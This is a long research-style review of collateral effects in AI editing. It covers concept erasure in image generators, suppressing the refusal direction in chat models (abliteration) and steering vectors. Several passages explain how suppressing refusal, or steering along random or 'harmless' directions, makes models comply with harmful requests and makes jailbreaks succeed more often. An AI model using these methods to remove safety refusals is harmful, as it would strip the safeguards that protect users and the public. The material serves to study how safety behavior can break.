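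That experiment also limits the finding that damage is local. The ten classes included things as different as a church, a golf ball, a French horn and a fish, yet UCE cut recognition of the five preserved classes to 49.5%. Erasing several concepts at once can evidently damage even distantly related ones.

### Why context and neighbors may conflict

An image generator can still produce an erased concept when the prompt doesn't name it. After ESD erased "horse", prompts that mentioned only horses' usual surroundings, such as jockeys and racetracks, still produced recognizable horses in 33.5% of images. Stronger erasure can prevent this, but Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that it must also damage related concepts, because the generator represents them in regions that overlap with the erased concept's.

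To measure the overlap, they run 50 prompts for each concept and record activations at one layer, halfway through generation. They then compute κ, the share of the target's activations that are at least as close to one of a neighbor's activations as a typical pair of the target's own are to each other. κ was 0.89 for dog, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle.

The argument gives a lower bound on the damage:

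γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

ε is the highest probability that any prompt still produces the target, and γ is the average distance the edit moves other concepts' activations. L limits how much the probability of drawing a concept can change when an activation moves by one unit. To lower the target's probability from 1 to ε, the edit must therefore move the target's activations by at least (1 − ε)/L. If a share κ of the other concepts' prompts lies in the overlap, the edit moves the activations for those prompts too.

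If ε is 0.05 and L is 0.1, the target's activations must move 9.5 units. Activations for other concepts must then move an average of at least 0.89 × 9.5 = 8.5 units when the target is dog, but only 2.6 units when it is castle.

Wang and colleagues tested 13 methods with four groups of prompts. Direct prompts named the target, indirect prompts mentioned only its usual context, neighbor prompts named related concepts, and control prompts named unrelated things such as a cactus or a jellyfish. The table shows results for five methods, as percentages averaged over dog, bear, horse, cat and castle. The last two columns are relative to the unedited model.

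| Method | Target absent when named | Target drawn from context | Neighbors preserved | Controls preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 58.7 | 100 | 100 |
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 | 98.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 | 89.1 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

None of the 13 methods averaged both above 90% on removing the named target and above 80% on preserving neighboring concepts. The closest, TRUST, reached 94.2% and 76.4%. A trade-off between removal and preservation doesn't explain all of the damage, because SLD let fewer targets return through context than STEREO did and still preserved three times as much of the neighboring concepts. STEREO was built to resist prompts optimized to recover a concept. This experiment didn't include such prompts, so STEREO may have a benefit that the table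 doesn't show.

Strong erasure also damaged unrelated concepts. When STEREO erased "horse", it preserved only 27% of the controls. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) likewise found that methods more resistant to attempts to recover a concept often did more damage to unrelated ones.

### How general is the limit?

The overlap helps predict which targets are hard to erase cleanly. STEREO preserved 32% of castle's neighbors but only 2% of dog's. Wang and colleagues also tested four methods on five more targets. On average, these methods preserved 65.0% of neighbors for snake, where κ was 0.37, and 58.8% for car, where κ was 0.83. That gap is about six points, while switching methods often changed the result by 50 points or more.

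On Stable Diffusion 1.4, only castle and snake, the two targets with the least overlap, gave results above both the 90% and 80% lines. On SDXL, a larger generator, ESD erased "cat" in 99% of images and preserved 90.9% of its neighbors. For castle, the figures were 91% and 85.0%. Overlap on SDXL was 0.65 for cat and 0.72 for castle, well above that of castle and snake on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so passing both lines doesn't always require low overlap. On FLUX, a newer generator, ESD preserved only 36 to 41% of the neighbors, although at least 95% of the controls survived. The researchers couldn't obtain a meaningful κ for FLUX, so those results show local damage but don't test the formula.

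The proof also assumes that at least a share κ of the other concepts' prompts lie in the overlap with the target, but κ is defined as the share of the target's region that other concepts overlap. Suppose the other concepts are five dog breeds and 95 unrelated things, with equal numbers of prompts. If only the breeds overlap with "dog", at most 5% of the prompts can lie in the overlap, even if κ is 0.89. The bound is more plausible for an average over close neighbors.

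The proof also assumes that the edit moves nearby activations by similar amounts. A method that separates donkeys from horses at another layer might move one without the other, so the limit applies only to edits that meet the proof's assumptions.

The list of neighbors, like an exposure mapping, also determines what the spillover estimate means. Dog's neighbors in this study were puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, all dogs. Under EraseBench's criteria, puppies and beagles should disappear along with "dog". By that standard, STEREO's 2% is close to complete success, and ESD's apparently clean erasure of "snake" is a failure because it still drew cobras and pythons. Cat is a better test because four of its five neighbors are other species. STEREO preserved only 28% of cat's neighbors, so erasure does damage related concepts, but less than the dog figures suggest.

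### A method that protects shared structure

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) argues that much of the damage comes from removing the wrong direction. An earlier method, AdaVD, removes whatever lies along the target's vector in the cross-attention layers. If the target is Snoopy, that vector probably contains features of cartoon characters in general, which the model also uses to generate Mickey Mouse.

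Their method, CARE, records vectors for a few concepts to keep, called anchors, and replaces the target's vector t with

d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹t

where the rows of B are the M anchor vectors. Here γ is a setting that controls the protection, unrelated to the γ in Wang and colleagues' bound. With one anchor at (2, 0), a target at (3, 1) and γ = 0.5, the new direction is (0.67, 2). The original vector pointed mostly along the axis that the target shares with the anchor, and the new one points mostly along the other axis.

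Upman and colleagues measured erasure with a CLIP score; a lower score means the image matches the target's name less well. They measured preservation with FID, a distance between two sets of images; a lower FID means less change. When they erased Snoopy, CARE lowered Snoopy's CLIP score to 19.42, compared with 20.28 for AdaVD and 28.51 for the unedited model. It also lowered the FID for Mickey from AdaVD's 5.72 to 4.43. The largest improvement was for celebrities. When they erased Bruce Lee, the FID for Tom Cruise was 5.89 instead of 13.11.

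Better preservation sometimes came with weaker erasure. When the researchers erased Snoopy and Mickey together, CARE had a lower (better) FID than AdaVD for all four characters and objects they wanted to keep. But CARE also left more of Mickey, whose CLIP score was 22.55 with CARE, 19.93 with AdaVD and 26.57 without erasure.

Stronger protection makes this conflict obvious. With γ at 0.05, erasing Bruce Lee barely changed images of Tom Cruise, but it also left Bruce Lee's CLIP score at 29.99, close to the unedited 30.77. At 0.2, Bruce Lee's score fell to 17.19 and CARE beat AdaVD on both measures. Using anchors closely related to Bruce Lee also weakened the erasure, probably because CARE then protected part of what it was supposed to remove.

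CLIP score and FID sometimes give conflicting results about preservation. After CARE erased only Snoopy, SpongeBob's CLIP score fell from 27.30 to 22.74, while AdaVD left it at 27.25. Yet CARE had the better FID for SpongeBob. The drop in CLIP score is odd because it almost disappeared when CARE erased Snoopy and Mickey together. These results are a reason to be cautious about the claim that CARE preserved the other cartoons better.

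CARE improves on AdaVD in many of these tests, but it doesn't refute Wang and colleagues, because the CLIP scores measure erasure on prompts that name the target. A racetrack-style prompt could still make the model generate the target.

### How an average hides the tigers

Many erasure studies check for side effects by generating images from thousands of everyday captions and computing a single FID. Most of those captions are unrelated to the erased concept. If 1% of them describe tigers and recognition of tigers falls by 73 points, as it did under Receler, average recognition falls by only 0.73 points.

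The two kinds of measure diverged widely in Bui and colleagues' results. When a method called Concept Ablation erased five of the ten object classes, the FID on everyday captions rose only from 16.1 to 16.6, but recognition of the five classes the method should have preserved fell from 97.6% to 66.5%.

FID also compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, without checking whether each image matches its prompt. After MACE erased "cat", Amara and colleagues asked the edited model for a tiger on a rocky outcrop with mountains and a blue sky. It drew parts of the scene but no animal. A set of attractive landscapes like that could have a good FID even if every tiger were missing.

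## How is refusal linked to a model's other behaviors?

Experiments on open models show that suppressing a model's tendency to refuse can change decisions that never involved a refusal. They also show that steering a model for a harmless purpose can make it comply with harmful requests. The experiments don't establish how much of each effect comes from refusal itself and how much from disturbing the model.

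Developers train chat models to decline dangerous requests, but the models often decline harmless ones too. Some people therefore publish versions of open models with refusal suppressed, and others use those versions to run agents. Anyone who runs an agent this way is relying on the model's other behaviors having stayed the same.

### One direction or several

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in activation space largely controls refusal in many chat models. Suppressing this direction made the models comply with requests they would normally decline, and strengthening it made them decline harmless ones. General abilities barely changed, which suggested that refusal was almost separate from the models' other behaviors.

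Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, later computed a separate refusal direction for each of eleven sets of prompts. Some sets contained requests for hate speech or help with crimes. Others gave the model a different reason to decline, such as missing information, a task beyond its abilities or a question that treats it as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarities between the eleven directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly at right angles. The similarities would be close to 1 if a single direction governed all these refusals.

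The eleven directions still have a lot in common. Strengthening any one of them made Gemma decline at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. Rates this close to 100% could hide differences, but the pattern was broadly similar at weaker strengths. The directions differed mainly in how the model declined. Some led to warnings about harm or illegality, and others to short expressions of confusion or reminders that the model isn't human.

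Suppression separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. When the safety-related direction was suppressed, the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of requests unrelated to safety. Suppressing what the eleven sets had in common reduced refusals of every kind. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusal has a shared core plus features specific to each reason for declining. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) supports the idea of a shared core, because refusal vectors built by different methods acted through parts of the model that overlapped by about 90% or more.

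Refusal is harder to target because it shares a core with other behaviors. A company that tries to stop its assistant from declining harmless questions may also make it less likely to point out that a question lacks a crucial detail, or that it can't open an attached file. These responses look like refusals, but making them less common would be a collateral change.

### Stock calls that never triggered a refusal

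To find out whether suppressing refusal changes unrelated behavior, it helps to have a task that the model never refuses. Aleksander Fafuła used one in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*. (Abliteration is the popular name for editing a model's weights to suppress its refusal direction.)

Fafuła tested the official versions of Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B and a version of each with refusal suppressed, both from the same third party. Each model played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. All four read the same analysts' briefs and the same debate transcript. Fafuła collected five answers for each of 60 companies in each of 18 weeks, or 5,400 calls per model. No model refused any of the 21,600 calls.

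Weekly share price movements are close to random, so a consistent difference between two models reflects their inclinations more than their skill. The table shows how the suppressed version differed from the original, with 95% confidence intervals. The self-criticism is a sentence each model had to write arguing against its own decision.

| Change | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that the share would rise, in points | +12.2 (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 (5.0 to 9.7) |
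| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| Words of self-criticism | +4.0 (3.8 to 4.2) | +7.4 (7.1 to 7.7) |
| Calls with a one-week horizon, in points | −0.24 (−0.54 to −0.02) | −42.0 (−46.5 to −37.5) |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words | −0.95 (−1.11 to −0.80) | −2.17 (−2.25 to −2.09) |

Both suppressed models were more optimistic and used fewer words of doubt. Qwen's stated confidence rose by 11 points on a 100-point scale, which would matter to anyone who acts only on confident answers, while Gemma's average fell by less than one point. The drop did not make Gemma less decisive, since all five answers agreed in 91 to 95% of cases in every model.

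Fafuła resampled whole weeks in the bootstrap because all the calls in a given week share the same market news. The resulting interval for Gemma's optimism extends about 3.7 points to either side of the estimate, compared with at most 1.9 if the calls were independent.

Eighteen weeks is a small sample for a bootstrap, and neighboring weeks may resemble each other. But in each family, the suppressed model was more optimistic in 16 of the 18 weeks. If each week were a fair coin flip, the suppressed model would be more optimistic in 16 or more weeks less than 0.1% of the time.

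The original and suppressed versions received identical evidence, so the rising market doesn't explain the difference between them. The index of large companies gained 15.4% over the period, which could make every model more optimistic, but the shift also appeared when the market fell (+9.0 points for Gemma and +10.3 for Qwen). The models also didn't simply get worse at the task. Every answer was in the required format, and Qwen's scores on the other instruction-following checks didn't change. Gemma got worse on one of these checks, naming a concrete event that would reverse its decision in 85% of answers, down from 95%. No model beat buying and holding the shares.

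The study can't show that the refusal direction in particular caused the shift. Fafuła compared each suppressed model only with its original, not with a copy that had a random direction suppressed, so perhaps any edit of that size would make these models more optimistic. The third party hasn't fully published its method, so the edited weights could contain other changes. The evidence also comes from one task, in Polish, with one assigned role. Fafuła notes that the models may have become more positive in general, which a test outside finance could check.

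### Planned tests that failed or changed

Fafuła preregistered three main hypotheses. The results confirmed the first, that suppressing refusal would increase optimism.

The second hypothesis was that the suppressed models would make fewer calls with a confidence of 0.45 or less. Almost no calls were that low in any model (0.2% at most), so there was almost no room for a decrease. The difference was zero in Gemma and −0.15 points in Qwen. Fafuła reports the hypothesis as not confirmed, then raises the threshold to 0.60 after seeing the data. At that threshold, Gemma's low-confidence calls rose from 16% to 30%, the opposite of what was predicted.

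The third hypothesis was that the suppressed models would express less doubt in their self-criticism. The plan required a fixed list of doubt words before the run, but Fafuła made it afterwards and so treats the result as exploratory. Both suppressed models used more concessions such as "although" and "despite". Counting these as doubt words changes Gemma's fall of 0.95 per 100 words to a rise of 0.43, while Qwen still shows a fall.

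Two other departures from the plan are less worrying. Fafuła had planned to merge the five answers for each company and week into one, but analyzed them separately and clustered by week, which allows for more dependence among them. The plan was to test the 40 mid-sized companies only if the 20 large ones showed an effect. Fafuła made that decision using a faulty Gemma run, but the effect was larger in the run that replaced it.

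A preregistered test therefore fully supports only the rise in optimism. The confidence result has narrow intervals, but confidence is one of several measures Fafuła could have emphasized, so another study should try to reproduce the result.

### Two software faults that looked like findings

Comparing a model with its edited version shows the effects of the edit only if nothing else differs between them. Fafuła found two other differences, either of which could have been mistaken for a collateral change.

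The first was in a pilot study of compressed models, which store each weight with fewer bits. Different software had compressed the original and the suppressed version. Suppression seemed to eliminate low-confidence calls in the pilot, but they became more common in the uncompressed Gemma models. The pilot's answers were also unstable. The five answers to each case disagreed 45% of the time, compared with 5 to 9% in the main study.

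The second fault was in a chat template, the file that formats messages for a model. The suppressed Gemma model came with an outdated template that wrapped its instructions in stray brackets and formatting codes. Fafuła noticed this by checking the exact prompts and their token counts, then discarded the run and collected all 5,400 answers again with the original template. The optimism effect grew after the correction, so a fault like this can hide a collateral change as well as create one.

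Researchers who run both versions themselves can avoid most of these problems by editing one copy of the weights and running both copies with the same software. When someone else has edited the model, comparing the rendered prompts token by token is an easy precaution.

### Why capability tests disagree

Studies differ on how suppressing refusal affects general ability. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, suppressed the refusal direction in six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, stayed within 2.1% of the original in every model, whether they suppressed that direction or random ones.

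Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested four models that reason step by step before answering, using competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and difficult reasoning puzzles. Scores fell in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically by a relative 5 to 30%, so a score of 50% would drop to between 35% and 47.5%. On a separate set of prompts, the models more often kept reasoning without finishing. For GPT-OSS-20B, the share of unfinished reasoning rose from 2.4% to 4.1% with one version of the refusal direction and to 39.9% with another.

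Differences between the tests probably explain part of the disagreement. An MMLU answer is a single letter, whereas a long solution can fail at any step. Suppose that suppressing refusal raises the chance of a mistake from 1% to 1.5% per step. On a one-step question, accuracy falls from 99% to 98.5%, a change that would be hard to detect in an MMLU score. On a problem that requires 50 correct steps, accuracy falls from 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, to 0.985⁵⁰, or about 47%, a relative loss of more than a fifth.

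Results for Gemma-3-12B provide some evidence that MMLU is insensitive to collateral changes. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim could not find a refusal direction for this model that kept the change in output probabilities within their limit, and they concluded that suppression removed a lot of ordinary behavior along with refusal. The model's MMLU score still changed by no more than 2.1%.

Differences between models can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B was in both studies and at least one of its three scores fell in the second. The effect may depend on whether the model is reasoning during the intervention. The interventions also differed. For the hard tests, Yamaguchi and colleagues used a direction computed from the models' reasoning. This direction generally had low cosine similarity with the one computed at the end of the prompt, and it may carry more of what the model needs to reason.

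An experiment could separate these explanations by suppressing each of the two directions in turn in Qwen3-8B and giving the model MMLU and the hard tests, with reasoning on and off. Every condition would need comparison runs that suppress random directions instead. The mathematics test would also need repeated runs because it has only 30 problems, so a difference of two problems changes the score by almost seven points.

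Neither kind of test would detect a change like the optimism in Fafuła's models, or the effects on sycophancy and moral judgment that Siu and colleagues found when they steered against refusal. In another example, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim asked models whether they had meant a response. Qwen3-14B initially said it had meant the responses it wrote freely 74.1 points more often than those that someone else had begun for it. Suppressing the refusal direction reduced this gap to almost zero.

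In the same model, suppressing random directions narrowed the gap by about as much, so the narrowing doesn't show that this kind of self-knowledge depends on refusal. There is better evidence for that in Gemma-3-27B, where suppressing random directions left a gap of 17.6 points on average and suppressing the refusal direction left a gap of 2.4. Other forms of self-report may be related to refusal in the opposite way. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a tension between refusal and a model's ability to notice that someone has steered it, and cites an experiment in which training a model to notice steering weakened its refusals.

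### When other steering weakens refusal

An intervention that doesn't target refusal can also weaken it. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered models along 1,000 random directions and gave them 100 harmful requests. Without steering, the models complied with none of the requests. With steering, Llama-3.1-8B complied 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 3.8%. Across the models and prompts they tried, random directions produced compliance rates of 1 to 13%.

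These failures don't come from a general breakdown. The model judge counted incoherent answers as safe, and when people checked the answers it had flagged, 94% were harmful. Llama's MMLU accuracy fell by less than one percent at the strength used.

They then steered Llama with features that represent harmless concepts, such as brand identity. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features, only a few of them active at a time. The compliance rate was 4.6%, the same as with random directions. That comparison used different layers for the random and harmless directions, so the match may be a coincidence. On a single request under identical conditions, harmless features raised compliance by 1 to 4 points more than random directions did. Much of the increase in compliance therefore seems to come from disturbing the activations, and a smaller part from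 the features themselves.

A feature that weakened refusal on one request usually had no effect on others, which makes the problem easy to miss. Suppose a developer's vector causes failures at the average rate of 4.6%, independently for each request. The chance of seeing no failure in n requests is

(1 − 0.046)ⁿ

which is 62% for ten requests. The developer would need 64 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Real failures may cluster in certain topics, so the requests should also cover many kinds of harm.

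Vectors built for practical purposes have similar effects. *Steering Externalities* (2026) describes vectors learned from harmless examples and intended to make models more compliant or to make them write in JSON, a standard data format. These vectors weakened refusal in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Gemma models and made jailbreaks much more successful. They made the models' internal representations of harmful prompts more like those of harmless ones, and made the models less likely to begin an answer with a refusal.

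*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* covers a wider range of traits, in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Without any jailbreak, steering typically raised or lowered the rate of harmful compliance by less than 15 points. With simple jailbreaks, the largest changes were a rise of 57 points and a fall of 50. Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally weakened refusal, while steering toward coordinating with other AI systems strengthened it.

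A stronger tendency to refuse can be undesirable. In the Qwen models, a vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights sharply increased refusals of harmless requests. Researchers who counted only harmful compliance might have recorded this as a safety improvement.

*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) casts doubt on one explanation of the sycophancy result, that a model eager to please will also please people who ask for harmful things. Adding vectors during training and removing them before the test lowered sycophancy in some models and raised it in others, but refusal of 296 clearly harmful requests did not consistently change with it. If sycophancy itself weakened refusal, changing it through training should have affected refusal, as the run-time vectors did. The run-time vectors may instead have acted on refusal directly.

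The next section takes up whether a vector's similarity to the refusal direction predicts how much refusal it costs.

### Hidden by refusal, or changed by the intervention?

If a model expresses a prejudice after someone suppresses its refusals, the intervention may have created the prejudice, or the model may already have had it and refused the questions that would have revealed it. Refusal can hide a trait. For example, according to *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering* (2024), steering Llama 2 Chat toward biased answers made it refuse instead, so counting biased answers would have missed much of the effect.

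*Silenced Biases* (2025) describes steering a model against refusal to uncover hidden biases. On a bias test modified to remove the option to decline, the unsteered model still refused 69% of the time. Steering lowered this to 37%, and more extreme biases appeared. Scores on the standard version of the test stayed about the same, which suggests that steering hadn't made the model more biased in general.

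The two sets of answers cover different questions, however. In an invented example, a model answers 30 of 100 questions, and 6 of the answers (20%) are biased. After steering, it answers 60. The original 30 answers haven't changed, but 18 of the 30 new ones are biased, so the rate doubles to 24 out of 60 (40%). A fair comparison uses only the 30 questions that the model answered both times, and it shows no change. This comparison can't show whether steering caused the bias in the 18 new answers, because there are no unsteered answers to compare them with.

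Fafuła avoided this problem by choosing a task that the models never refused, and argues that refusal therefore had not been hiding the optimism. This rules out hidden answers, but the features behind refusal also affect tone, so they might still have made the original models more cautious. Fafuła also argues that releasing a hidden tendency should raise confidence in every model, whereas Gemma's fell. This argument is weaker, because the hidden tendency could differ between models and Gemma's average barely moved.

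A better design would look for the hidden trait in the unsteered model. If the model declines a question on some attempts and answers it on others, the researcher can sample it many times and collect the answers. For multiple-choice questions, the researcher can compare the probabilities the model gives to the options, even when it would decline to choose. If the trait existed before steering, it should show up in these measurements.

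Another check is to vary how strongly refusal is suppressed. If refusal was hiding a trait, the trait should become more visible as refusals decline, then level off once they stop. A trait that keeps growing after that point probably comes from the intervention. Random directions would again serve as the control.

The most convincing test uses a trait that the researcher already knows about. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) does this with models that process both images and text, injecting a concept into the model's activations and asking whether it notices an injected thought. With one prompt, the model reported nothing until the researchers added a further direction. It then reported a thought in 80% of trials and correctly identified it in 38.7%, with one false alarm on 12 neutral images. With another prompt, the same direction produced false alarms 83% of the time, including invented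 thoughts such as "apple". The first result suggests that the direction released a report the model had been withholding, but with the second prompt it mostly made the model say yes.

A researcher could adapt this to refusal by training two copies of a model, giving only one a preference for a made-up brand, and then teaching both to decline questions about brands. If suppressing refusal reveals the preference only in the copy trained to have it, refusal was hiding the preference. If both copies start to favor the brand, the intervention produced the preference.

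## Can collateral change be predicted or avoided from the geometry of directions?

The angles between steering vectors predict collateral change only weakly. Forecasts that also use the model's later layers are somewhat more accurate, and correcting vectors for their overlap can make steering more selective. But even vectors at right angles can change the same behavior, so the steered model still needs testing.

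### Cosine similarity as an exposure mapping

In the toy model with two-dimensional activations, each unit of steering toward concision changed the uncertainty coordinate by −0.6, the cosine similarity of the two directions. Engineers apply the same rule to real models when they compare a new vector with a list of known directions. They use cosine similarity as an exposure mapping, treating cos(v_i, v_j) as behavior j's exposure to steering on behavior i.

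This mapping is symmetric, so it can't account for the pairs of behaviors in which Ong and colleagues found effects of opposite signs.

They also tested how much of the cross-effect matrix cosine similarity can predict. They set one behavior aside, fitted a straight line relating effect to cosine similarity across the other pairs, and used the line to predict the effects to and from the missing behavior. After doing this for every behavior, they calculated

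R² = 1 − Σ(M_ij − M̂_ij)² / Σ(M_ij − M̄)²

where M_ij is a measured effect, M̂_ij is the prediction and M̄ is the average effect. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average every time scores 0.

Plain cosine similarity explained 6% of the variance in side effects in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen2.5-7B. The best of several variants reached 23%, but which variant was best depended on the model. Removing the steering vectors' shared component raised the figure from 1% to 23% in Gemma-3-12B and lowered it from 19% to 3% in Qwen. An engineer would have to measure the side effects first to know which variant predicts them.

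Asymmetry explains only part of why cosine similarity predicts these effects poorly. Any matrix of effects is the sum of a symmetric part, made of the averages of M_ij and M_ji, and a remainder that no symmetric measure can capture. The remainder accounts for 35 to 41% of the squared size of these matrices, so a perfect symmetric measure could capture around 60%, or somewhat less excluding each vector's effect on its own behavior. Cosine similarity captures far less.

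The result also depends on adding every vector at the same layer. In a smaller experiment on Gemma-3-4B, where each of 26 behaviors had its own layer, cosine similarity did not predict collateral change. That experiment also used fewer prompts and different strengths, so the difference in layers may not be the only reason.

### Does similarity to the refusal direction predict a loss of refusal?

The most common version of this check compares a new vector with the refusal direction, and researchers disagree about whether it works. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* links the changes in jailbreak success described earlier to overlap between the steering vectors and the refusal direction. Korznikov and colleagues did not find overlap a reliable guide, and neither did Ong and colleagues.

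A low cosine similarity between a steering direction and the refusal direction doesn't guarantee that steering will leave refusal unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and Pan and colleagues calculated that two random vectors in a space of that size have an average absolute cosine similarity of only 0.012. A random direction is therefore almost at right angles to the refusal direction. Yet in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, steering in random directions raised this model's compliance with harmful requests from zero to 4.6%.

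For each of three models, Ong and colleagues took all the working vectors, about 50, and correlated their similarity to the refusal direction with their measured effect on refusal. If similarity predicted the effect, the correlation would be clearly positive, since a vector that points toward refusal should increase it. The correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11. The 95% confidence intervals all included zero, and their upper ends were between 0.06 and 0.19, which rules out a moderate positive correlation but doesn't show that the true value is zero.

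These findings may be compatible. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* included jailbreaks, while Ong and colleagues used borderline requests without jailbreaks, and overlap with the refusal direction might matter more when a prompt is a jailbreak. The studies may also have used different refusal directions. Joad and colleagues found that a single model can have several, so a steering vector could overlap strongly with one and very little with another.

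A vector that points strongly away from the refusal direction will probably weaken refusal, but a vector at right angles to it can still weaken refusal by some other route. A developer could reasonably use the overlap to decide which vectors to test first, but a low overlap isn't a good reason to skip testing a vector.

### Following a vector through the later layers

Ong and colleagues built a better predictor by treating the steered behavior and the measured behavior differently. Their forecast for the effect of steering behavior i on behavior j is

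M̂_ij = ⟨Wv_i, r_j⟩

where the angle brackets mean a dot product. It has three parts:

- v_i is the steering vector, which enters at a layer near the middle of the model, such as layer 16 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B.
- W is a matrix that estimates what a change at that layer becomes four or five layers later. They fitted it with ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights, using the model's activations at both layers.
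- r_j is a probe, here a linear formula that predicts the judge's score for behavior j from the activations at the later layer.

Multiplying v_i by W carries the push forward, and the dot product of the result with r_j estimates how much that push changes the score. Fitting W and the probes took between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers per model, compared with about 128,000 steered answers for the full matrix. The method also applies to behaviors without a working steering vector, because behavior j needs only a probe.

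In the toy model, the concision vector is (0.8, −0.6) and the uncertainty vector, scaled to length 1, is (0, 1). Suppose the later layers keep the first coordinate and add half of it to the second. The concision vector then becomes (0.8, −0.2), and the uncertainty vector stays at (0, 1). If the uncertainty probe is (0, 1) and the concision probe is (1, 0.3), the forecasts are

- concision's effect on uncertainty: 0.8 × 0 + (−0.2) × 1 = −0.2
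- uncertainty's effect on concision: 0 × 1 + 1 × 0.3 = +0.3

The forecasts have opposite signs, which cosine similarity could never produce, because it is −0.6 in both cases.

### How accurate is the forecast?

Ong and colleagues tested the method on new vectors by holding out all the effects of one steered behavior at a time and predicting how steering it would change the other behaviors. They scored each prediction by its rank correlation with the measured effects and averaged the scores over the held-out behaviors. The table covers the 37 to 46 behaviors per model that the probes could recognize reliably in unsteered text.

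| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Whitened cosine similarity | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Full forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the most similar measured vector | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

With a measured behavior held out instead of a steered one, the full forecast scored 0.27, 0.34 and 0.37. It beat plain cosine similarity in all six comparisons, five significantly, but only matched whitened cosine similarity in two. Whitening rescales the activations so that directions with a lot of variation count for less.

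A rank correlation of 0.27 to 0.39 is modest. The forecast is right about which of two behaviors will rise more 58 to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With all 67 behaviors included, the correlations for new vectors fell to between 0.22 and 0.30.

The forecast also depends partly on steering experiments, because Ong and colleagues chose the penalty strength in W by checking which value best predicted the measured effects of the other behaviors. Someone without such measurements would have to use a fixed penalty. With a fixed penalty, the scores for new vectors were 0.27, 0.33 and 0.35, and the advantage over whitened cosine similarity was no longer significant in the Gemma models.

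The sign of an effect is easier to predict than its rank. The forecast got 68, 78 and 71% of the signs right in the three models among the 10% of effects it rated largest, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Cosine similarity got 66, 75 and 67% right on its own top 10%, and the difference between the two methods wasn't statistically significant. The forecast's clearer advantage is that it covers more behaviors, since 19 to 28% of the effects it flagged were on behaviors with no working vector to compare.

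The forecast is most reliable for effects that turn out to be large. When an effect was in both the forecast's top 10% and the actual top 10%, the forecast got its sign right at least 90% of the time. But the forecast's top 10% included only 18 to 23% of the largest effects. Flagging half of all effects caught 62 to 69% of them but left a much longer list to check.

In the cross-effect matrices, some behaviors changed easily whichever vector was added, so a simpler rule is better than the forecast at finding the behaviors that will change most. The rule is to pick the five behaviors that other vectors have changed most on average. Of these picks, 42 to 54% are among the largest effects, compared with 25 to 34% of the forecast's top five. A developer who already has a measured matrix can use these averages to decide which behaviors to check and the forecast to guess which way each will move.

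In the table, copying the side effects of the most similar previously measured vector gave better predictions for a new vector than the forecast did. Cosine similarity identified that vector, so it seems more useful for choosing a past experiment to consult than for predicting an effect directly.

The length of Wv_i roughly predicts how disruptive a vector will be overall. Its rank correlations with a vector's average side effect were 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65. Disruptive vectors also had lower maximum strengths, because they broke the text sooner. After controlling for maximum strength, the correlations fell to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the first was no longer significant.

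Most of the error comes from the probes. Ong and colleagues ran the steering, recorded the real change in activations and applied the same probes to it. This improved the scores for new vectors only in Gemma-3-12B. When they refitted the final step to measured side effects, the correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.70, so the changed activations contain much more information about the side effects than the probes extract. Probes learn to recognize a behavior in ordinary text, and the directions that best identify it may not be the ones through which steering changes the behavior.

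### Choosing features that steer cleanly

Engineers can choose, from many candidate vectors, the ones likely to have few side effects, rather than predict the side effects of a given vector. The candidates come from sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features. Each feature has its own direction, and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of the directions of its active features. For example, an activation might be 3 times a "medicine" direction plus 1.5 times a "question" direction, with thousands of other features at zero. To steer with a feature, engineers add its direction to the model's activations.

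Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, studied 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Duan added each feature's direction at the last token of various Wikipedia passages and measured two properties. The first is stability:

stability = average of |cos(Δ_c, Δ̄)|

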